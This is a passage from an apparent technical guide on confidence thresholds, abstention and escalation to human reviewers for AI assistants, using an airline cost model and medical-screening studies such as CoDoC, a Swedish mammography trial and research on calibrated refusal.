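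In the study's example, a woman has back pain and is losing feeling in her legs. One version of the system asks whether she was recently injured, and the simulated patient replies that the information isn't in the record, so the question uses up a turn without producing any information. The benchmark allows ten questions per case. If each one carries a penalty of 0.5 for the user's lost patience, as in the airline example, eight questions carry the same total penalty as passing the case to an employee.

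Halevy and colleagues also tested ways to decide when the model has enough information to answer. Several methods prompted the model to rate its confidence and withheld answers rated below 0.8. Another method generated one reply with the patient's details and another with "N/A" in their place, then compared the token probabilities. If the probabilities are about the same, the details had little effect on the model's confidence.

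When the model had to decide in the first turn, this comparison beat methods based on stated confidence on three of four small open models, by up to 28 percentage points in accuracy among answered questions. The gain is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on development data and required only three answered questions, so high accuracy could come with very low coverage. The method also needs two generations per question. An operator could try the same comparison after a search. If the model's confidence is the same with and without the retrieved page, the page probably added little.

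An assistant can find the right document and still misread it. It can also be too confident when the relevant evidence is buried, as Claude Fable 5 was. The operator should therefore grade a sample of answers that followed a search and calibrate their scores separately.

Overlapping errors limit how much a chain of models can help, because a larger model that tends to fail on the same questions as the small one is less useful as a check. The same overlap made early declining worthwhile for Zellinger and colleagues.

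### Why the second check must be different

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random variation but not bias. Suppose a confidence score is always 0.10 too high and also varies at random by about 0.10. The typical error of a single score is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14. Averaging ten scores divides the random term under the square root by ten, which lowers the typical error to 0.105, but no number of repeats can lower it below 0.10.

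A check that has the same bias as the model passes many of the model's wrong drafts. The next table shows how the results of the airline example change with the share of wrong drafts that pass, when the check costs 0.5 and passes 95% of correct drafts.

| Wrong drafts the check passes | Confidence range worth checking | Largest saving per draft |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53–0.95 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.68–0.93 | 1.3 |
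| 60% | 0.75–0.89 | 0.6 |
| 80% | None | None |

If 60% of wrong drafts pass the check, the expected loss from checking a wrong draft is 0.5 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 14.1. For a draft with probability *p* of being correct, the expected loss from checking is 14.1 − 13.4*p*. This is lower than the loss from escalating when *p* is above 0.75, and lower than the loss from sending when *p* is below 0.89. If more than about 79% of wrong drafts pass, the check isn't worth running at any *p*.

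An operator who tests two checks separately can easily miss the errors they share. Suppose each check passes 20% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong drafts pass both. But if the second check passes 80% of the wrong drafts that passed the first, 16% pass both, and the second check has achieved very little. The operator should therefore test the second check only on drafts that passed the first.

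Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a different model is likely to be a better second check than another prompt to the same model. But even two unrelated models can give the same wrong answer if both learned last year's baggage rule. In that case, only checking the answer against the current rule will reveal the error.

### Avoiding needless tests

An indeterminate result can harm patients by leading to tests or treatment they don't need. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, studied 326 women with cancer in one breast who were eligible for surgery that removes only the tumour. Of those with an uncertain variant, 25% had both breasts removed, compared with 15% of those with a negative genetic result. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and cancer stage. Earlier population-based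 studies mostly found no such difference, and Nunez and colleagues call their finding hypothesis-generating.

A change in care after an uncertain result may not be caused by that result. *Diagnostic Yield and Clinical Actionability of Genetic Testing in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cites a study in which doctors changed the care of 86% of patients with possibly significant variants and 67% of patients with benign ones, so many of the changes in the first group would probably have happened anyway.

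Detecting smaller abnormalities doesn't always help patients either. An editorial from the British Cardiovascular Society discusses a trial that compared a more sensitive troponin test, repeated after one hour, with an older test repeated after three. Among patients with low troponin levels, the newer approach was associated with more deaths and heart attacks in the long term. The trial changed both the test and the timing, so we can't tell which was responsible.

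These findings are a reason to limit follow-up tests, but they don't show that a single cut-off would be better. It would label the same doubtful patients positive or negative, and some of those wrongly labelled positive would also get needless treatment. The LEGEND trial, by Greenslade, Parsonage and colleagues, tested a rule for stopping early when the first troponin level was very low. ReachMD's *LEGEND Trial Shortens Emergency Department Stay With Troponin Strategy* (2026) reports that patients with a level of 2 or less had hospital stays 3.6 hours shorter on average and less cardiac testing. The trial found no difference in heart problems over 30 days.

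Genetic laboratories also limit follow-up by reporting uncertain variants to only some patients. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting an uncertain variant that fits a patient's symptoms, but generally not one found in a person without symptoms or a family history. A variant is less likely to cause disease in people without either, so follow-up is less likely to find anything.

Under the cost formula, an assistant should take another step only if the expected cost of that step, including the decision that follows, is lower than the cost of the best decision available now. Suppose a draft starts at 0.60 and the airline has two independent checks that each pass 20% of wrong drafts.

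1. At 0.60, checking costs 3.5 and escalating costs 4, so the assistant runs the first check. If the draft fails, its chance of being correct falls to 0.09, and the assistant escalates.
2. If the draft passes, its chance rises to 0.88. Sending it would cost 2.5 and a second check 1.6, so the assistant runs the second check. If the draft fails this one, its chance falls to 0.31, and the assistant escalates.
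3. If the draft passes again, its chance is 0.97. Another check would cost 0.9 and sending costs 0.6, so the assistant sends the answer.

If the second check instead passed 80% of the wrong drafts that got past the first, running it would cost 2.7, and the assistant should send the draft after one check. Repeating the first check on the same evidence would add cost without raising the chance that the draft is correct. Because the rule evaluates only one check at a time, the assistant can occasionally stop too early when two checks together would be worth their cost but the first alone would not.

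The operator also needs a default for steps that never finish, such as a clarifying question the user doesn't answer or a search that hangs. Most of the Heidelberg patients in the observe zone never had a usable third sample, and their doctors had to decide without it. An assistant can set a time limit for each step and, if the time runs out, choose the best remaining option, which may be to give a partial answer or pass the question to an employee.

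## Pass uncertain cases to a person

Employees can often answer questions that an assistant can't, but a low confidence score doesn't guarantee that they can. Suppose the airline's assistant has two drafts, each with a 60% chance of being correct. One is about a refund, and the employees who handle refunds are right 95% of the time. The other is about the opening hours of a lounge run by another company. Employees can only consult the same outdated web page as the assistant, and they are right 65% of the time.

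As before, a wrong answer costs 20 and escalating costs 4. Sending either draft costs 8 on average. Escalating costs an average of 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 for the refund question and 4 + 0.35 × 20 = 11 for the lounge question. The assistant should therefore escalate the refund question and send its draft for the lounge question, although both drafts have the same score. If *h* is the chance that the employee answers correctly, the answer threshold is *h* − *A*/*E*, which is 0.75 for the refund question and 0.45 for the lounge question.

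### Learning to defer

Researchers call this problem "learning to defer", which means learning when to pass a case to another decision-maker, usually a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues that presented the idea as a way to make a model and a person more accurate and fairer together. These methods usually model the person's performance explicitly, which a plain confidence threshold does not. Some train the model and the deferral rule together. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a two-stage version that keeps the model fixed and learns only the rule, which suits an operator who rents a model from another company.

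An experiment with two AI systems shows why the second decision-maker's skill matters. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model handed its least confident decisions in a game to a slower model that reasoned before deciding. When the fast model was the better of the two, handing over decisions never raised accuracy above the fast model's alone. The fast model's low-confidence decisions were weaker than its others, but the slower model was no better at them.

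The model's uncertainty is still useful when the rule takes the person into account. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) tested this on chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around the lungs. An ordinary learning-to-defer rule passed 69% of patients to doctors. A rule that also used the model's uncertainty passed on 36% and had the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

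### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied the rule to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). Their system, CoDoC, which appeared in a journal in 2023, is an add-on to an existing diagnostic program. For each past case, it needs the program's score, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

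For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the program and the clinicians are right, separately for people with and without the disease. Cancers are rare in screening, so it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores to stop a handful of cases from determining which scores go to clinicians. An "advantage function" then compares the program with the clinicians at each score, weighting sensitivity and specificity as the operator chooses. Clinicians get the cases at scores where they do better, typically the middle ones (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). These scores form an indeterminate zone whose boundaries depend on the clinicians as well as the test.

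The main test used the records of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months of screening. In the UK, two radiologists read each image, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
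| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives compared with the radiologists, although the specificities in the table imply closer to 20%. The radiologists' workload would have fallen by 66%. These results come from old records, and radiologists might perform differently if they saw only the doubtful images.

How well the approach works also depends on the diagnostic program. For tuberculosis X-rays, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the scores could have made a significant difference. This can happen if the score doesn't indicate which cases the clinicians would judge better. The gains are larger when people and models are good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing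 deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at finding early scarring of the liver. Combining them reduced radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

### Language models and their reviewers

Some language model systems still choose which cases to send to a person by the model's confidence alone. *HARISSA* (2026) sends a person the least certain 8.7% of answers to a set of medical exam questions, which removes 32% of the wrong answers. Choosing the same number at random would remove about a quarter as many. This shows that the confidence score ranks answers well, but not that the person would answer the questions they receive correctly.

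*READY or Not* (2026) estimates the reliability and cost of the model and the human review together, then selects the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. A reviewer's reliability can change during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work treats it as fixed. They use a person's recent results to predict changes from causes such as fatigue. If the airline's employees are right 95% of the time in the morning and 85% late in a shift, the answer threshold should fall from 0.75 to 0.65.

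### A trial with 105,934 women

A Swedish trial tested using AI scores to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk image and two read each high-risk one, and the AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

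| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one is due or within two years. The trial mainly tested whether using fewer readers would lead to more of them. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that radiologists had 44% less reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

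The higher sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously, because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been detected within two years, and it will take longer to learn how much early detection helped these women. The trial also can't separate the effect of the highlighting from the effect of choosing between one reader and two. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were fairly experienced.

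At least one radiologist in the trial read every image, so no woman got a clear result from the AI alone. An airline that copied this design would have one employee check every answer and a second check the riskiest. The trial supports using scores to decide which cases get more human attention, but it didn't test sending answers that no person has seen.

### When reviewers run out of time

An airline that gets 10,000 questions a day and escalates 18% of them sends 1,800 to its employees. At five minutes each, these take 150 hours. If only 60 hours are available, employees can answer 720, so the airline can escalate only 7.2% of questions. Keeping the threshold at 0.80 would leave 1,080 escalated questions unanswered each day, and after five days the backlog would be seven and a half days' work.

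The airline should instead use the 720 places where they save the most. The next table assumes that employees are always right and uses an invented distribution of drafts.

| Chance that the draft is correct | Drafts per day | Cost of sending | Saving from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 300 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 420 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 480 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 8,200 | 1 | None |

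The drafts at 0.30 and 0.50 fill all 720 places, so escalating one more would push out another. The best use of an extra place would be a draft at 0.65, which would save 3. Adding this lost saving to the escalation cost of 4 gives an effective cost of 7, so the answer threshold falls to 1 − 7/20 = 0.65.

The assistant then sends 1,080 drafts that it would have escalated if there were enough staff, and about 318 of them are wrong. The shortage costs the airline and its passengers 2,040 a day. Each extra hour of review covers 12 questions and saves a net 36 until the drafts at 0.65 run out after 40 hours. After that, each extra hour saves a net 12.

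If declining a question carries a penalty of 6, the assistant should not send drafts at 0.65, because sending them carries a penalty of 7. Declining caps the effective penalty for escalating at 6, so the threshold falls only to 0.70. The assistant sends the drafts at 0.75, and employees take 720 of the other 1,200. The remaining 480 passengers learn that no answer is available.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that falls as the queue for review grows. The penalty for reviewing a question includes the future delays that adding it to the queue would cause. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Without the waiting penalty, the threshold would be 0.75. With it, the formula gives at most 0.69, because the expert finishes a question in only 35% of rounds.

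Saketos and colleagues' system learns how accurate each confidence level is from an expert's corrections, so it gets no feedback on the answers it sends without review. If the first few drafts at some level happen to be right, it may stop escalating drafts at that level and miss later errors. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They assume that experts are always right, so an operator would still have to measure the experts' errors.

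### Reviews that never happen

Escalating a case achieves little if nobody completes the next step. In some countries, fewer than 10% of babies with a positive HIV test result get the confirmatory test. For indeterminate results, Vojnov and colleagues recommend repeating the test on the same sample before asking the mother and baby to return. They cite a study suggesting that this would resolve more than 95% of them. An airline can likewise finish every lookup that needs nothing from the passenger before asking them to wait or call back.

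Sometimes the next step isn't available to everyone who needs it. *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses p-tau217 blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in memory clinics. About 20% of patients might need a brain scan or spinal-fluid test to confirm the result. Some health systems can't provide that many, so patients would wait a long time for a diagnosis or treatment.

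The operator should count these losses in the cost of escalating. If a fifth of escalated passengers never get their answer, and each failure adds 10, the average cost rises from 4 to 6. The threshold then falls from 0.80 to 0.70, but fixing the follow-up would be better than sending more doubtful answers.

### Reviewers who follow the draft

A reviewer who accepts every draft adds cost and delay without correcting anything. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, choosing ones on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to this advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem but did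 not remove it.

These participants were not professional reviewers, and an assistant's drafts are not always wrong. But reviewers get the drafts most likely to be wrong, so even a moderate tendency to accept them matters. To counter this, employees could write down their own answer before seeing the draft. If this takes seven minutes instead of five, 60 hours cover only 514 questions, so the airline might reserve it for the most costly ones. But seeing AI output doesn't always make people worse. The Swedish radiologists saw the AI's highlighting and found more cancers with the same specificity.

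### Users who go elsewhere

Users may not wait for a person, or may stop using an assistant that often abstains. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied an assistant that answers questions from World Bank reports. With a library of about 50 reports, it abstained on 40% to 70% of questions, and some users switched to other tools. The developers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports and kept the same standard of evidence. Abstentions fell to about 10%, and users the researchers interviewed saw the remaining abstentions as a sign of caution. Attitudes may also have changed because the larger library made the assistant more useful.

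User ratings are a poor guide for setting the threshold. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. They were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones. An operator who adjusted the threshold to raise satisfaction would therefore send more wrong answers. However, the participants had not asked the questions themselves and would not suffer from a wrong answer.

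### What to tell the user

People generally accept an uncertain result if they understand why they got it. In a WHO survey that Vojnov and colleagues describe, 85 programme managers, 146 health workers and 587 people with HIV gave their views on the indeterminate range for babies. More than 85% of each group accepted it as a way to prevent unnecessary lifelong treatment, and at least 60% preferred a full explanation of the result. Several also warned against confusing or worrying caregivers.

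Hazan and colleagues recommend telling patients before the test that the result may be intermediate and agreeing on what would happen next. In one of their invented cases, a 71-year-old woman who forgets names has an intermediate p-tau217 result, and her chance of having Alzheimer's pathology stays at about 50%. Her doctor explains that the cause of her forgetfulness is uncertain, mentions that her hay fever tablets may contribute, and arranges another assessment in 6 to 12 months.

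Giving a reason helps less when abstentions are frequent. When Nahar and colleagues showed people two refusals among 18 replies, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. None of these messages offered a next step. Some AVA users found its abstentions rude, and Karnatak and colleagues recommend following a refusal with something the assistant can do instead.

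For the airline, a suitable message might be: "I can't confirm whether your ticket is refundable, because the fare rules I found conflict. I've passed your question to our refunds team, who will reply by 3 p.m. today. Please don't cancel before then." This gives the customer the reason, the next step and a deadline, and helps them avoid a costly mistake. The deadline has to reflect the team's actual backlog. If employees are a week behind, the assistant should give a date a week away or decline the question.

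Abstentions can affect users differently depending on how they rate their own skills. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed 455 people who made financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group was told that the adviser would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two of their first six decisions. Everyone got sound advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, abstentions raised acceptance of this later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment. An assistant for the airline's own specialists could therefore abstain more freely than one for passengers, who may need more help after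 an abstention.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, the message must direct the user to emergency care at once. If a passenger writes that her father has collapsed with chest pain at the gate, the assistant should tell her to call the emergency number and alert the nearest staff. This instruction should not depend on a confidence score or wait in a queue. The assistant can notify an employee at the same time, but replying "our team will reply within two hours" would be dangerous.

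Recommending outside help once may not be enough. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, in 99.7% of conversations. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. On average, the least persistent chatbot stopped recommending help almost immediately, while the most persistent continued through 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, the newer version persisted less.

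The most persistent chatbot rarely asked whether the user was safe after the subject changed, so persistence alone is not a good measure of safety. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from public suicide-prevention courses, which teach people to understand and help overcome such barriers. Researchers have yet to test whether chatbots that do this lead more people to seek help. But a user who has no phone or fears the cost of an ambulance needs a different way to reach care, and the assistant can suggest one only if it asks what is stopping them.

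## Get the model to abstain at the stated threshold

Suppose the airline instructs its assistant to answer only if it is at least 80% sure. A passenger asks about a refund, and the assistant answers "yes" with a stated confidence of 60%. That confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but the assistant still answered below the threshold. This is common, so an operator has to decide where to apply the threshold and then check that it works.

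### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* points more on average than abstaining. A model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, gains about 10 points and loses no points for its wrong answers. Training that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess.

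Better models will not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, points out that no model can reach 100% accuracy because some questions have no available answer. But a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, with a threshold *t* and the matching penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026 tests this on four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 3 and 9), all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

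A negative score means that the share of the model's answers that were correct was below the threshold. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right (70%), its score at a penalty of 3 is 42 − 3 × 18 = −12, whereas always abstaining would score zero.

In other experiments, models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty.

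### Where the instruction fails

Moon lists three things a model needs to follow a stated threshold. It must have abstaining as an available reply, compare its chance of being correct with the threshold, and have a usable estimate of that chance. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on each requirement.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. After Moon added a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. The models were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

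Moon showed the models a candidate answer, its chance of being correct, and a threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models only had to compare two numbers, without having to judge their own accuracy. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which frontier models made better choices when researchers posed the decision separately or split it into steps.

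A model can also use its confidence but apply a different threshold from the stated one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this implicit threshold, which is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers gave each model 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for abstaining. They fitted a curve that relates the chance of abstaining to confidence and question difficulty. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in this study when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. It should have answered every question, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

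### A gate outside the model

The most direct remedy is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether to abstain by comparing the confidence score with the threshold. If the score doesn't depend on the threshold, raising the threshold can't increase the number of answers.

A gate can work even when a model doesn't use its own confidence to decide whether to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty and asked them for a numerical confidence. According to Moon's summary, changing the penalty hardly affected how often the models abstained, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores.

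The gate still depends on a good score. Moon asked a model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "True", and recalibrated that probability on marked answers. When the marked answers came from the same set of questions as the test, the gate clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. The difference was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon calibrated the gate on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the gate did worse than the "I abstain" line at 0.75.

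How much computation an abstention gate adds depends on the score it uses. Zhang and colleagues note that semantic entropy adds computation to every question, while a probe adds very little once it has been trained.

### Instructions that state the stakes

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt for operators who can't see token probabilities or hidden states. The prompt contains a request for the model's confidence, the payoff for each outcome, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Answering is better when *p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.4, so these payoffs imply a threshold of 0.70.

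Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention to find out how often the model would have been right. The table shows results for two models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure topics. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to the published figures. The confidence gate's threshold was set to match I-CALM's coverage rather than to 0.70.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Errors among answers | Correct drafts withheld | Average payoff |
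|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53% | 1% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 53% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gate on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 18% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96% | 68% | 0.3% | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 0.2% | 12% | 99% | 0.40 |
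| Llama 3 8B | Gate on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 36% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% | 0.21 |

I-CALM made both models much more cautious, but neither met the implied threshold. Only 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer, with 68% of its answers right, but its average payoff was 0.37, while a model that always abstained would have earned 0.40.

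Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. They measure quality as sensitivity to wrong drafts plus specificity, minus one. The 28.7% is an average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini. The case for using the prompt instead of a gate on stated confidence is therefore weakest for GPT-5 mini.

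Removing the payoffs from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and the error rate among its answers from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles raised coverage to 68% and the error rate to 42%. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers.

However, the payoffs did not control abstention precisely. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs with GPT-5 mini. The next table includes the thresholds implied by the payoffs.

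| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong drafts withheld | Correct drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still sent 68% of its correct drafts when the reward was 40, which is high enough that no answer could be worth giving. An operator can use such a prompt to make a model more cautious, but has to find the right wording by trial and error and can't calculate it from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

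The prompt needs only one model call and no training. Its main drawback is that the model withholds some correct answers. Zong and colleagues tested the prompt only on short factual questions, so its effect on long replies is unknown.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can change the incentive that made the model guess. Mohamadi and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer, and train a separate model for each value of *L*. The next table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. The scores are per 100 problems and are calculated from the published rates.

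| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each model does best at the penalty it was trained for. Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lost only one correct answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for every wrong one it prevented, which is worthwhile only if an error is very harmful.

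A high penalty can also teach a model to stop answering. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%, so stopping training too soon would have produced a nearly useless model.

Training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, but their model responded only weakly to the penalty. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. Their trained model's abstentions also hardly depended on the threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where it should always answer.

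Their second approach worked better. The model states a confidence *p* with each answer, and the reward is the average of what it would earn if a gate applied every possible threshold to *p*. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, this average works out as

2*p* − *p*² for a correct answer, and −*p*² for a wrong one.

If the true chance of being correct is *q* and the stated confidence is *p*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. For example, when a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if its stated confidence is 0.6, but only 0.20 if its stated confidence is 1. The highest expected reward is *q*², so improving accuracy also raises the reward available.

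Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training for accuracy and 0.71 for GPT-5. The model solved 40% of the problems, compared with 36% after ordinary training and 68% for GPT-5.

Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions, which the training did not include. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues compare that error to those of some frontier models, but it is still very large. The model was right on only 6% of these questions, so an operator would have to recalibrate its scores before using them.

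In the version that worked, the model supplies a better confidence score, and a gate outside the model applies the threshold to decide whether to answer. The method adds training costs and requires questions whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Most customer service questions don't have such answers.

### Better answers or better abstentions

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors only because training also improved its answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A gate withholds 40 of its answers, 30 of them wrong, which leaves 10 errors among 60 answers (17%). After training, the model also abstains on 40 questions, including 30 it used to get wrong, but it has learned the right answers to five of the other 10. It now makes 5 errors among 60 answers (8%), even though its abstentions are no better chosen than the gate's.

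Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects for TruthRL, a training method that scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. They compared it with a gate on the untrained model at the same coverage, using three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the untrained model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a gate that used semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

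They therefore trained models for accuracy alone and put a gate on the result. In the opening trivia example, a gate on the untrained model let 73% of answers through, and 22% of those were wrong. At the same coverage, the error rate was 16% for TruthRL and 18% for the accuracy-trained model with a gate. Across all 27 comparisons with TruthRL, though, accuracy training plus a probe-based gate had the lower error rate in 17, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Most of this advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

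The stronger argument for the gate is that it lets an operator change the threshold without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. Across those rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a lower reward didn't always make the model answer more. Adding a gate to a model trained this way can reduce its coverage further but can't recover the answers it has learned to withhold. An airline that wants one threshold on weekdays and another at weekends would need two trained models, or one model with a gate.

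Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but refitting the probe on the trained model largely avoided this. All these results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions, so they could differ for larger models or longer tasks.

### Abstention on medical questions

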